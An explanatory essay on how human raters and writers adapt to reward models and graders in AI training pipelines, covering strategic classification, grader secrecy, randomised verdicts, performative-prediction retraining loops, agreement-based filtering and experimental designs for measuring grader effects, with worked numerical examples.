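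Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, in which case the policy will improve applicants' skills. Or good programmers may just be more likely to contribute, in which case the policy will lead to more contributions but no more skill. The company's records from before the policy could look the same in both cases.

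Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design incentives for improvement must also be able to work out what causes what. Suppose answers with more sources tend to be more accurate, and a designer is asked for a grader that will raise accuracy when writers can change only the number of sources. If sources cause accuracy, such a grader exists. If they are only a symptom of it, nothing the writers can do will help, and the designer has to report failure. Either result shows which causes which, and observational data can't generally settle that.

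Miller and colleagues show that a grader based entirely on a symptom can still bring improvement if doing the real work is the easiest way to produce that symptom. For instance, summarising a source well may not itself make an answer accurate, but reading the source may be the easiest way to write the summary.

The problem isn't hopeless, however. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not "hardness results per se", because experiments can establish causes. A developer could ask a random half of its writers to add sources and have experts check whether their answers contain fewer errors than the others'. It can't safely infer the effect from a reward model, because a feature can predict people's choices very well without making a response better. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers with links that didn't work.

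### When the report is the label

The pass-mark example assumes that the truth about people stays the same when they change their features, an assumption that *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies and relaxes. The assumption is reasonable for a padded answer, because padding doesn't make the answer better or worse. It fits a rater badly, because the developer uses her choice as the correct label. If she changes her choice to suit the grader, the label changes too, and nobody has a record of what she would otherwise have chosen.

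A grader can therefore work as designed while the data get worse. In Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury does badly when it accepts people who didn't deserve to be accepted. But a developer that keeps only raters who agree with its reward model may accept exactly the raters it meant to and still learn little from them beyond what the model would have predicted.

The effort involved is different as well. Raising the pass mark to 11 worked because weaker writers needed more padding to reach it, and padding took effort. For a rater, clicking on one answer takes no more effort than clicking on the other, and most of the effort goes into reading them. Suppose an honest comparison takes six minutes and matches the reward model 75% of the time, while guessing the model's choice from length and layout takes one minute and matches it 85% of the time. The rater values her time at $15 an hour and earns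 $2 for each match. An honest comparison earns her $1.50 on average and costs $1.50 of her time, so she gains nothing. A guess earns her $1.70 on average and costs 25 cents of her time, so she gains $1.45. Even if her honest judgment matched the model every time, she would gain only 50 cents.

The method of working out a best response still applies to raters, but the usual remedy, a stricter standard, makes this problem worse. A rule that dropped everyone below 80% agreement would remove the honest rater and keep the one who guesses. These figures are invented, and a developer would have to find its own by timing raters and testing how well simple rules of thumb predict its reward model.

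### Whether to publish the grader

The basic case for secrecy is that writers who don't know what earns points will find it hard to score well with little effort. This explains why OpenAI's contractors, when they suspect a colleague of using AI, are not allowed to tell that colleague what made them suspicious. Björkegren and colleagues describe secrecy with regular updates as the usual approach in industry. However, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a retrained model soon runs into the same problem.

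The Kenyan experiment gives some evidence that secrecy works. Participants received messages offering up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. Björkegren and colleagues varied how much people knew about the rule behind the guess. Disclosing the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, but by only about 8% for models built around measurements of how hard each habit is to change. A developer therefore has much less to lose by publishing a grader designed with gaming in mind than by publishing an ordinary one.

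Secrets leak, however, and people can work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. Hardt and colleagues gave both reasons for not relying on secrecy, though they allowed that it might sometimes be necessary. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people game a rule they have only partly worked out. It defines the *price of opacity* as a grader's error rate when it is secret minus its error rate when it is public.

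In the example of the writers and the pass mark of 11, keeping the mark secret can cause errors. The developer chose 11 assuming that everyone would know it. A writer at 8 who has heard that the mark is 10 spends $2 to reach 10 and fails. A writer at 7 who has heard that it is 12 decides that $5 is too much and doesn't try. Both deserved to pass, and would have passed if the mark had been published. People who pad stop as soon as they think they have reached the pass mark, so a small mistake about what it is can make many of them fail.

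Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, using Hardt and colleagues' gaming-resistant method as the grader. Simulated borrowers saw a sample of other applications and their outcomes, inferred a rule and changed their own applications to suit it. With small samples, secrecy lowered the grader's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, far more than most real applicants could see, it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. When borrowers had very few examples, the secret grader turned down about half of the deserving ones whom a public grader would have approved.

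These two experiments had different results, since even the gaming-resistant models in Kenya did slightly better when kept secret. The simulated borrowers always acted on their best guess, however poor it was, but real people who are unsure may not change their behavior. Ghalme and colleagues also found that secrecy made the grader more accurate in one artificial population. On balance, secrecy seems most useful when producers know very little and have no way to learn, which is hard to count on when hundreds of them share a Slack channel.

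Secrecy also favours people with connections. In the Prosper data, Ghalme and colleagues let simulated borrowers learn from their friends and friends of friends. One would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed it and was refused too. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. A contractor who works alone or joined last week has less idea than others of what the grader rewards. Among raters, this can affect the data as well as the pay, because the project will tend to keep people who are good at finding things out, whether or not they are good at judging answers.

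Some institutions might be tempted to publish one grader and use another. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) show that an institution that chooses the two separately can often do better, by its own measure, than an honest one. It can't do worse, because it can always make the two identical. Their example is an airline that shows one price on comparison sites and charges another on its own site. They also found that users aren't protected enough even when institutions count harm to users as a loss to themselves, perhaps because users might leave.

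Something similar could happen unintentionally in a data project. Its managers might ask raters for their own opinions in the guidelines, but keep those who agreed most with the reward model. The project would then gradually replace raters who believed the guidelines with raters who didn't.

A developer can publish its criteria without publishing every check. It can tell raters that some questions have known answers, but it has to keep secret which ones, since these "gold questions" test very little if raters can recognise them.

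### Random checks

A developer can also publish everything except the outcome of a random draw. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider an institution that has several graders and picks one at random for each decision. The best such mixture is at least as accurate as the best single grader, because using one grader all the time counts as a mixture. They proved that the best mixture is more accurate if the best single grader makes mistakes and there are two equally good graders that people can't game with the same change.

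Suppose a weak answer can get past one grader if its writer spends $3 on citations, and past another if she spends $3 on structure. Passing is worth $4, so she gains $1 by gaming either grader if she knows which one she will face. If the developer instead picks the grader by tossing a coin after she submits, preparing for one costs $3 and gets her through half the time, which is worth $2 on average. Preparing for both costs $6, more than passing is worth, so she is better off preparing for neither.

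The protection from choosing a grader at random depends on when the writer learns which one was drawn. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes between setups where people learn the result of the draw before they respond and setups where they don't. If the writer knows that this week's grader rewards citations, she spends her $3 on citations and passes. Rotating graders on a schedule that producers can find out therefore gives very little protection.

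Braverman and Garg randomise the verdict instead of the grader. The chance of passing rises gradually with the score, with no sharp cut-off. In the $4 example, the developer could pass nobody at 4 or below, 20% of answers at 5, 40% at 6, 60% at 7, 80% at 8 and everything from 9 up. Another point is then worth at most 80 cents and costs $1, so nobody pads. Among the hundred writers, 88 get the right result on average. A fixed mark of 10 gets 90 right, but costs deserving writers $1.50 each. They proved that if costs meet a few natural conditions, and the aim is to maximise accuracy minus the effort of deserving people, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to change.

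They also identify two obstacles. First, people with identical work get different results, which may be unacceptable or even illegal. Second, the developer has a reason to break its word, because once nobody is padding, a plain cut-off at 7 would give perfect decisions. If writers expect the developer to switch to that cut-off, they will start padding again.

Where the reward is money, a developer can get around both obstacles by paying the average instead of holding the lottery. A writer at 7 gets $2.40 for certain instead of a 60% chance of $4, and writers who do the same work get the same pay. With a pass mark of 11, the developer pays out $160, and the writers spend $100 of it on padding. This sliding scale also pays out $160, including $24 to writers at 5 and 6, but nobody spends anything on padding, and every deserving writer ends up with more. The developer can then use a cut-off of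 7 to choose which answers go into the training data, and get every decision right, provided that being chosen brings the writer nothing extra. If being chosen also leads to more work, writers have a reason to pad again.

The scale deters padding only if the pay for each point is less than the cost of faking it, so it stops working when padding gets cheap. If faking a point costs ten cents, the pay for the best and worst answers on a ten-point scale must differ by less than a dollar. If an honest point costs more than a padded one, as it does when checking takes three minutes and padding takes one, the scale also gives writers no reason to improve. To pay for checking but not padding, the developer needs a grader that scores them separately.

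## Predicting what retraining on adapted data does

A producer's best response describes a single round, in which the developer sets a grader and people adapt to it. The developer then trains the next grader on the work they submitted, and they adapt again. With weekly updates, as in Bai and colleagues' work, a project can go through dozens of rounds in a year. Small errors may die out or grow, depending mainly on how strongly people respond to the grader.

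In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out a general theory of such loops, which they called *performative prediction* because the prediction changes the data it is supposed to predict. This can happen without anyone trying to game the model. In one example from the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation app recommends the quickest road after a concert, and so many drivers follow the advice that the road jams.

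Write $\theta$ for a model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people produce while the model is in use. The function $D$ is the *distribution map*. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the penalty for the model's error on a piece of data $z$, the model's *performative risk* is its average penalty on the data it gives rise to:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The model appears twice because changing it alters both the predictions and the data.

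A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so a developer who retrains on those data gets the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither property implies the other, and that stability is much easier to check. Checking for stability requires only data from the model in use, whereas checking for optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

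### How a small bias grows

Suppose people would like a chatbot's replies to have a warmth of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Call this true value $m$. Raters report how warm they think replies should be, and a grader pays them more for reports close to its own value, $g$. They respond by moving a fraction $e$ of the way from their honest view towards $g$. A small bias $b$ also enters every round, perhaps because the instructions contain mostly warm examples. The average report is then

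$$m + e(g-m) + b$$

The developer makes this average the new $g$ and starts again. The value stops changing when $g$ equals the average report, which happens at

$$g = m + \frac{b}{1-e}$$

In an illustration with $e = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, the grader settles at 6.5, an error of 0.5. Without conformity, the error would have been 0.1, so conformity has multiplied it by five. The table starts from a grader that is exactly right.

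| Round | Grader's value | Average report | Gap the developer sees | Grader's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.000 | 6.100 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 6.100 | 6.180 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 6.180 | 6.244 | 0.064 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 6.244 | 6.295 | 0.051 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 6.295 | 6.336 | 0.041 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 6.433 | 6.446 | 0.013 | 0.433 |
| Eventually | 6.500 | 6.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

This looks like steady progress to the developer because the grader predicts the reports more accurately every round, even as it becomes a less accurate model of what people want.

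The grader at 6.5 is both stable and optimal. If the penalty is squared error, the performative risk is the squared gap between the grader and the average report, plus the variance among raters. At 6.5 the gap is zero. If the grader were set at the true value of 6, reports would average 6.1, so the risk would be slightly higher. The risk measures the model's error against adapted reports and doesn't take into account what people honestly want.

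Conformity alone does no lasting damage. If $b$ is zero, the grader eventually settles at 6 wherever it starts, although one that starts at 8 would still be at 6.2 after ten rounds. The greatest risk therefore comes from small biases that recur every round, such as slanted instructions or a layout that always puts one kind of answer first.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study whether a model can be trusted outside the group that reacted to it. In one of their cases, a navigation company shows a new model's predictions only to selected users in San Francisco and trains on how they drive. Raters are in a similar position because they respond to the grader's verdicts, which the chatbot's eventual users never see. Rodemann and colleagues warn that in the worst case, the people in such a sample make the predictions come true, so the model looks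 accurate on them and fails elsewhere. The limits they prove on this error depend partly on how many people in the sample changed their behaviour. The navigation company can count the drivers who took another route, but a developer usually can't see which raters would have answered differently without the grader.

### Why retraining settles

The warmth example converges because $e$ is less than 1. The general condition from 2020 has the same logic, with three quantities:

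- *Sensitivity*, $\varepsilon$: the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
- *Smoothness*, $\beta$: the most that the slope of the penalty can change when the data shift by one unit.
- *Strong convexity*, $\gamma$: how sharply the penalty curves upwards on either side of its lowest point.

Take two models whose settings are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slopes that training follows differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. A steeply curved penalty holds its lowest point in place, so the two retrained models end up at most

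$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

apart. If $\rho$ is below 1, every round brings any two models closer together, and they all end up at the same stable model. With half the squared error as the penalty, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so in the warmth example $\rho$ is just $e$. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 6.5.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, covers a case closer to reward models. It splits people's answers into a part that doesn't depend on the model, the *stable signal*, and a part that follows the model's own prediction. Call the strength of the second part $f$. For a choice between two answers, suppose the log-odds of choosing A are the honest reward gap $s$ plus $f$ times the gap in the current reward model. Retraining on such choices gives a new gap of $s + f \times$ (old gap), and when $f$ is between 0 and 1 this settles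 at

$$\frac{s}{1-f}$$

If 60% of honest raters prefer A, $s$ is 0.41. With $f = 0.5$, the gap doubles and 69% end up choosing A. With $f = 0.8$, the gap grows fivefold and 88% end up choosing A.

Hardt finds this fairly reassuring because A still ranks above B. If clicks on a platform are 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to an item's quality, repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality. But the size of the gap matters in RLHF, because a reward that is five times too large can outweigh the penalty for drifting and push the language model further than raters' honest views would justify.

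The stable signal also includes anything else that doesn't depend on the model. If tired raters always favour a confident tone, retraining amplifies that preference along with their preference for accuracy.

Retraining on adapted data gives extra weight to the features whose effect on the reward raters can most easily guess, and this can change how answers rank. Hardt allows $f$ to differ from case to case, in which case each gap grows by its own factor. Suppose raters compare two answers with a plain one. The more accurate answer has an honest gap of 0.6, and the longer one has a gap of 0.2, so honest raters choose them over the plain answer 65% and 55% of the time. If raters can't tell how the reward model scores accuracy, that gap stays at 0.6. But they can easily see that it rewards length, so $f$ is 0.8 there and the gap grows to 1.0. The longer answer now wins 73% of its comparisons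 and outranks the more accurate one.

If $f$ is above 1, the gaps grow without limit. For models trained on squared error, Hardt shows that a penalty on large scores restores convergence if it is strong enough to offset the feedback. When $f$ is 1.5, scores grow by about half each round. With a penalty that halves every retrained score, they are multiplied by 0.75 each round instead, so they settle, but the penalty doesn't make anyone's reports more honest.

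Adding labels from people whom no model grades helps more. If a quarter of each round's warmth reports come from such raters, the average moves only 0.6 of the way towards the grader instead of 0.8, and the final error halves to 0.25. Some error remains because these raters read the same slanted instructions. Hardt proves a similar result for language models trained partly on text from earlier models: any fixed share of real text eventually brings them back to the real distribution.

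Developers rarely throw old data away, and keeping it slows the growth of error. If the warmth project starts with one honest batch of reports and trains on everything collected so far, its error after ten retrainings is 0.17, compared with 0.45 when it trains on only the latest batch. With further retraining, the error still approaches 0.5. If the developer then corrected the instructions, the error would fall just as slowly.

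### When the optimal model is the wrong one

In the warmth example, the stable model and the optimal model are the same, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that they can be far apart. Retraining can even settle on the model with the highest performative risk. In another of their examples, retraining settles at $\mu$ however strongly the model affects the data, and the extra risk compared with the optimum grows with $\mu^2$.

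A version with raters shows why a developer might not want the optimum. Suppose reports always average 6, the honest value, but their standard deviation is half the grader's value, so they become more scattered as that value rises. Retraining settles at 6, where the average squared error is 9, all of it due to scatter. The optimum is 4.8, which is wrong about the raters' average but reduces the error to 7.2 by making their reports easier to predict. Being 1.2 too low adds 1.44 to the error, while the variance of the reports falls from 9 to 5.76.

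Finding the optimum also takes many deployments. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) describes a method that needs no theory of how people respond. At each step, the developer deploys one slightly altered model for each adjustable setting to see how people react, then deploys the proposed change as a trial. A model with ten settings therefore needs eleven extra deployments per step. The search may also stop at a model that small changes can't improve but a large one could, because performative risk can have several low points even when the ordinary penalty has only one.

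### Graders that cause sudden changes

The convergence condition assumes that people's behaviour shifts gradually with the model. Pass marks break this assumption, because a tiny change to a grader can move an answer from fail to pass, and the writer then stops changing it. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that such jumps can leave no stable model.

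One of their mathematical examples fits a project that accepts only questions the current model gets wrong. Suppose the model can lean towards chemistry or law, and writers submit questions from whichever subject it is worse at. If it leans towards chemistry, they submit law questions. The developer retrains on those, the new model leans towards law, and the writers switch back to chemistry. The cycle never ends if the developer trains on only the latest batch each time. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a loop like this self-negating, whereas raters who move towards their grader create a self-fulfilling loop.

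Even when a stable model exists, finding it may take too much computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once $\rho$ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models. A *stable mixture* is a set of models, with a probability for each, such that no single model would have done better on all the data the mixture produces. In the chemistry and law example, the developer can use two models that lean very slightly in opposite directions, each half the time. Questions then arrive in equal numbers from both subjects, and no other model would do noticeably better on them.

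They proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that many ordinary learning methods already produce such a mixture, if the developer keeps every version and picks one at random. The drawback is the number of versions, which grows as a power of the accuracy required. The newer method needs far fewer:

1. Take the range of settings still under consideration and deploy a model from near the middle.
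2. Collect people's responses and work out which way the settings would have to move to reduce the error on them.
3. Discard the part of the range that lies in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat until very little of the range is left, then calculate how often to use each of the models tried.

For a model with $d$ adjustable settings, this method gets within $\epsilon$ of stability after roughly $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. They assume nothing about how people respond, but they do require the penalty to be convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in). If $\rho$ is 1 or less and the penalty curves steeply enough, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model that has its average settings.

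A scoring rule that adds up ten features could meet these conditions. At a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, ignoring constant factors, which is many but feasible for a project that retrains weekly. For a reward model with billions of parameters, the formula gives an impractical number of deployments, and the model's penalty isn't convex either. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which no mixture comes close to stability.

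The theory also assumes that people respond fully to the current model and forget earlier ones. But raters need time to learn how a new grader works, and they may keep habits from the last one. A stable mixture is also no more accurate than a stable model, so in the warmth example the method would still reach 6.5, just sooner.

### Dropping labels that disagree

In the examples so far, the developer trains on everything people submit. Many developers filter the submissions, which can distort the data even if nobody adapts.

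Suppose honest raters choose the longer of two answers 55% of the time, and the reward model scores longer answers higher. The developer treats disagreement with the model as a sign of carelessness and drops half of the choices that conflict with it. Out of 100 choices, all 55 for the longer answer stay, along with 22.5 of the other 45, so longer answers are preferred in 71% of the remaining data. If a third of the dissenting raters also start choosing the longer answer to keep their jobs, 70 choices favour length and 15 of the other 30 survive, which raises the share to 82%.

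In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate of 55% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20, 71% to 0.89 and 82% to 1.54. The filter alone makes the next reward model's weight on length more than four times that of the raters, and conformity raises it to nearly eight times.

The effect of further rounds depends on the filter. If the developer always drops half of the choices that dissent from the reward model and raters stay honest, longer answers win 71% of each new batch. But suppose the developer drops a larger share when the reward model is more confident. If the model gives the longer answer a 55% chance of winning, the developer drops 55% of the dissenting choices, and longer answers win 73% of what is left. The next model gives the longer answer a 73% chance, so the developer drops 73% of the dissenting choices. The share won by longer answers rises to 82%, 87% and 90% over the next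 three rounds and continues towards 100%, although raters' honest choices are still split 55 to 45.

Removing people has a similar effect. Fybish and Susnjak describe *sampling feedback loops*, in which a model's decisions shrink a group's share of the training data and may eventually remove the group entirely. In a hypothetical project, a fifth of raters prefer short answers for good reasons. Each round, the project drops 30% of them and 10% of everyone else, then hires replacements who resemble those who stayed. After five rounds, the group falls from 20% of raters to about 7%.

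### Learning only from the people who were accepted

A developer that removes raters no longer learns what ratings they would have given. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study this problem in the case of a lender that sees every application but learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. They prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can end as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even when applicants don't respond to the model.

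Their proof uses a simple case. Every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a trait that the model may count against them. The lender chooses only how heavily to weigh that trait, from zero to some maximum. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero. With any weight above zero, the lender accepts only the one in ten without the trait, so it never sees that the others would have repaid too. It sees that everyone it accepted repays and raises the weight to the maximum.

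Valdrighi and colleagues propose filling the gap with caution. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment, using similar people it accepted in the past, and trains against a pessimistic estimate within that range. One round of this differs from training on complete data by at most some amount $\kappa$, which is small if the lender rejects few people or the ranges are narrow. If retraining on complete data would shrink distances by a factor $\eta$ each round, the total error eventually stays below

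$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}$$

This has the same form as $b/(1-e)$ in the warmth example. With a factor of 0.8, a small error in each round can again grow to five times its size.

They tested the method on simulated loans based on American credit scores, over 400 rounds of retraining. It came closer to the model that a lender with complete information would reach than any alternative they tried. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as one that trained only on the latest accepted applicants, so keeping more data on accepted applicants does not solve the problem by itself.

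Filtering choices by agreement is worse than the lender's problem in one respect, because the developer is selecting on the answer itself. This distorts the result even for the comparisons it keeps. A lender accepts people for their features, so its repayment records are correct for the kinds of people it accepts. However, the developer has already paid for the dropped choices and can go back to them as long as nobody deletes them.

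Raters who have left the project are more like rejected borrowers. The plausible ranges depend on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, and the lender can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate that speed in one experiment by accepting a few applicants at random. A developer could similarly keep a few randomly chosen raters who fail its filter.

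### Does filtering mostly remove noise?

Developers have good reason to filter, because some raters click at random. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to judge from a post how long its author would stay in a city. The researchers discarded about 30% of the answers because the workers had failed basic checks or appeared to be clicking at random.

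They also filtered workers by agreement. For each batch, they estimated every worker's competence with a statistical method that relies heavily on how well workers' answers match, then removed the lowest scorer. They repeated this until Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, reached at least 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68. They had collected five answers per task, and an average of 2.5 per post remained after filtering.

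A filter like this can reach its target by removing a minority view. If six of ten careful raters hold one opinion and four hold another, 47% of the possible pairs agree. If the project keeps removing the rater who agrees least with the others until more than 70% of pairs agree, it removes three of the four dissenters, and the majority's share rises from 60% to 86%. The higher agreement is not evidence of which side was right.

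The remaining workers also disagreed often with the language models that Yu and colleagues used as a second set of annotators, despite agreeing closely with one another. Given three durations to choose from, the workers and the models chose the same one for only 36% of posts. In about half of all cases, one side chose less than a day and the other chose more than a month. The researchers attributed much of this to identifiable mistakes, such as reading a post about lockdown as a sign of a two-week stay. They may well be right, but they had to examine the disagreements to find this out, because the agreement score could not have shown it.

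The proportion of noise in what an agreement filter removes depends on how divided the honest raters are. Suppose 30% of choices are random clicks and the rest are honest, with 55% of the honest ones favouring the longer answer. If the reward model also favours longer answers, 15 random clicks and 31.5 honest choices out of every 100 go against it. If the developer drops half of these, about two-thirds of the discarded choices are honest. The filter raises the share for longer answers from 53.5% to 70%, whereas removing only the random clicks would have raised it to 55%.

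The objection is stronger for clearer tasks. If 95% of honest choices agree with the model, only 3.5 of every 100 choices are honest disagreements, and about four-fifths of the discarded choices are random. With this many random clickers, honest disagreements outnumber random choices among those discarded once more than about 21% of honest choices disagree with the model. If only 5% of choices are random, the threshold is under 3%. An agreement filter is therefore most likely to discard honest disagreement on projects that have already screened out careless raters, and those projects need the filter least.

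Some checks catch careless work without favouring either answer. For example, Yu and colleagues required workers to spend at least five seconds on each task. A developer can also show a rater the same pair twice, with the order reversed, and see whether the rater picks the same answer. This catches someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who always prefers the shorter answer.

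## Testing whether the grader has changed the data

Raters may start choosing longer answers more often after a reward model begins to grade them. They may be doing this to get better grades, or a new batch of prompts may suit longer answers. Raters may also have become more skilled and noticed details they used to miss. Or months of seeing the model's grades may have changed which answers they think are better. Taking the grades out of the pay formula should help if raters are choosing for the money, but it won't undo a real change of opinion.

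Labels can have problems even when raters are not acting strategically. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers and identified five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity.

Some explanations are easier to tell apart once the reward stops or the grader changes:

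| Explanation | Direction of the change | After the reward stops or the grader changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Either way | No pattern |
| Learning the task | Towards answers that independent experts prefer | Persists |
| A real change of opinion | Often towards the grader | Persists, at least for a while |
| Working to the grader | Towards the grader | Fades, or follows the new grader |

A habit learned for money can outlast the money, so a change that reverses is stronger evidence than one that persists.

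### Changes that reverse and changes that last

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) includes an experiment in which 1,138 people described how they approach tasks on two occasions at least four days apart. The researchers randomly told them that an AI or a human would assess them. In the first round, people expecting an AI rated themselves 5.85 out of 7 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for those expecting a human. People described themselves as more analytical when the assessor switched from human to AI, and as less analytical when it switched from AI to human. Their actual thinking habits are unlikely to have changed with the assessor within days.

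Nobody had told these participants what the AI valued, so they were guessing. The setting was job and college selection, but raters might also change their answers as soon as they learn that a model grades them, before they get any feedback.

Other changes last. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, researchers randomly assigned 199 people to do a visual classification task with or without an AI that made systematic errors, then took the AI away. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors, although they could do the task well alone and the errors were noticeable.

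Judgments can also drift slowly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people worked with a biased AI that they believed was another person. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. The AI didn't grade their work, so a gradual move towards a model's answers doesn't prove that people are gaming it.

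### Four designs

A developer can separate these explanations with four designs, listed from strongest to weakest:

1. Randomise which raters see the grader's feedback.
2. Keep a group whose pay doesn't depend on the grader, and compare how much each group changes.
3. Compare reports before and after a grader update.
4. Put the same question to the same person twice.

Randomly choosing which raters see the grader's verdicts works because new prompts and growing experience affect both groups alike. If the groups' choices then differ by more than chance can explain, the feedback is responsible. Raters may be learning from the feedback or matching the grader to earn more, so it helps to randomise pay too. If raters on a flat rate change their choices as much after seeing the verdicts as raters who earn more for matching them, the extra pay isn't the reason for the change.

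The developer should analyse everyone it assigned, including people it later dropped, because dropping dissenters by itself raises agreement with the grader. Keeping the groups in separate chat channels also helps, since raters share what they learn.

If the developer can't randomise, the comparison group might be staff on an hourly wage. These staff may differ from other raters in experience or taste, so the developer should compare changes in each group rather than levels. The hourly staff also have to believe that nobody is grading them. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants at a recruitment company that hadn't told them who assessed them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more.

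### Is a six-point difference enough?

Suppose a developer uses an ungraded comparison group and records how often raters prefer the longer answer, with 1,000 independent judgments in each cell:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded raters | 55% | 63% | +8 points |
| Ungraded raters | 55% | 57% | +2 points |

The ungraded group's 2 points estimate what would have happened without the grader, which leaves 6 points for its effect. A share $p$ based on 1,000 judgments has a sampling variance of $p(1-p)/1000$. Adding the four variances and taking the square root gives the standard error:

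$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45+0.63\times0.37+0.55\times0.45+0.57\times0.43}{1000}}\approx 0.031$$

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 6 ± 6.1 points, or −0.1 to 12.1. The test is inconclusive because the grader may have had no effect or an effect twice as large as the estimate. The developer would need about 2,100 judgments per cell for an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point effect.

Random assignment would have made these numbers more informative. Randomised groups should start out alike, so the developer could have decided in advance to compare only the final shares. The gap between 63% and 57% has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 10.3 points.

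Real judgments aren't independent, though, because a rater who likes long answers will favour them again and again. Suppose each cell's 1,000 judgments come from 20 new raters making 50 each, and two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The variance then grows by a factor of

$$1+(50-1)\times0.05=3.45$$

The standard error of the 6-point estimate rises from 3.1 to 5.8 points, which widens the interval to about −5 to 17. Even the randomised comparison becomes inconclusive, with a standard error of 4.1 points.

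Collecting more judgments from the same raters helps little. With 20 raters per cell, the standard error of the 6-point estimate can't fall below 4.9 points no matter how many judgments each one makes. If each rater made 50 judgments, the developer would need nearly 150 raters per cell for the same 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Following the same raters through both periods cancels out their fixed tastes, but not differences in how much they adapt. A simple approach is to calculate each rater's change between the periods and compare the average change in each group, so that the sample size is the number of raters.

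### Teaching people to choose by a rule

The closest experiments on preferences show that people's choices can change a lot without any reward for conforming. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes for a delivery van and asked them to choose one from each pair. Participants knew that the van loses points for moving, gains one point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

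Two sensible rules for choosing between routes can conflict. One favours the route with more points so far, and the other the route with better decisions. A van that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may be chosen under the first rule but not the second.

The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and tried to move their choices towards a rule in three ways: showing them the relevant numbers, training them to use the rule and rewording the question. They also tested whether the training carried over to a new game. The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule.

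| Method | People per group | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Better decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Better decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Better decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
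| Rewording the question | 9 | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Better decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The training also changed the question people answered. Those trained to judge by points had to say which path had the highest score so far, while the control group said which path they preferred. The trained group could therefore answer without changing their preferences. Afterwards, they rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Their choices seem to have changed more than their opinions. A developer could, at little cost, ask its own raters how often they agree with the rule they apply.

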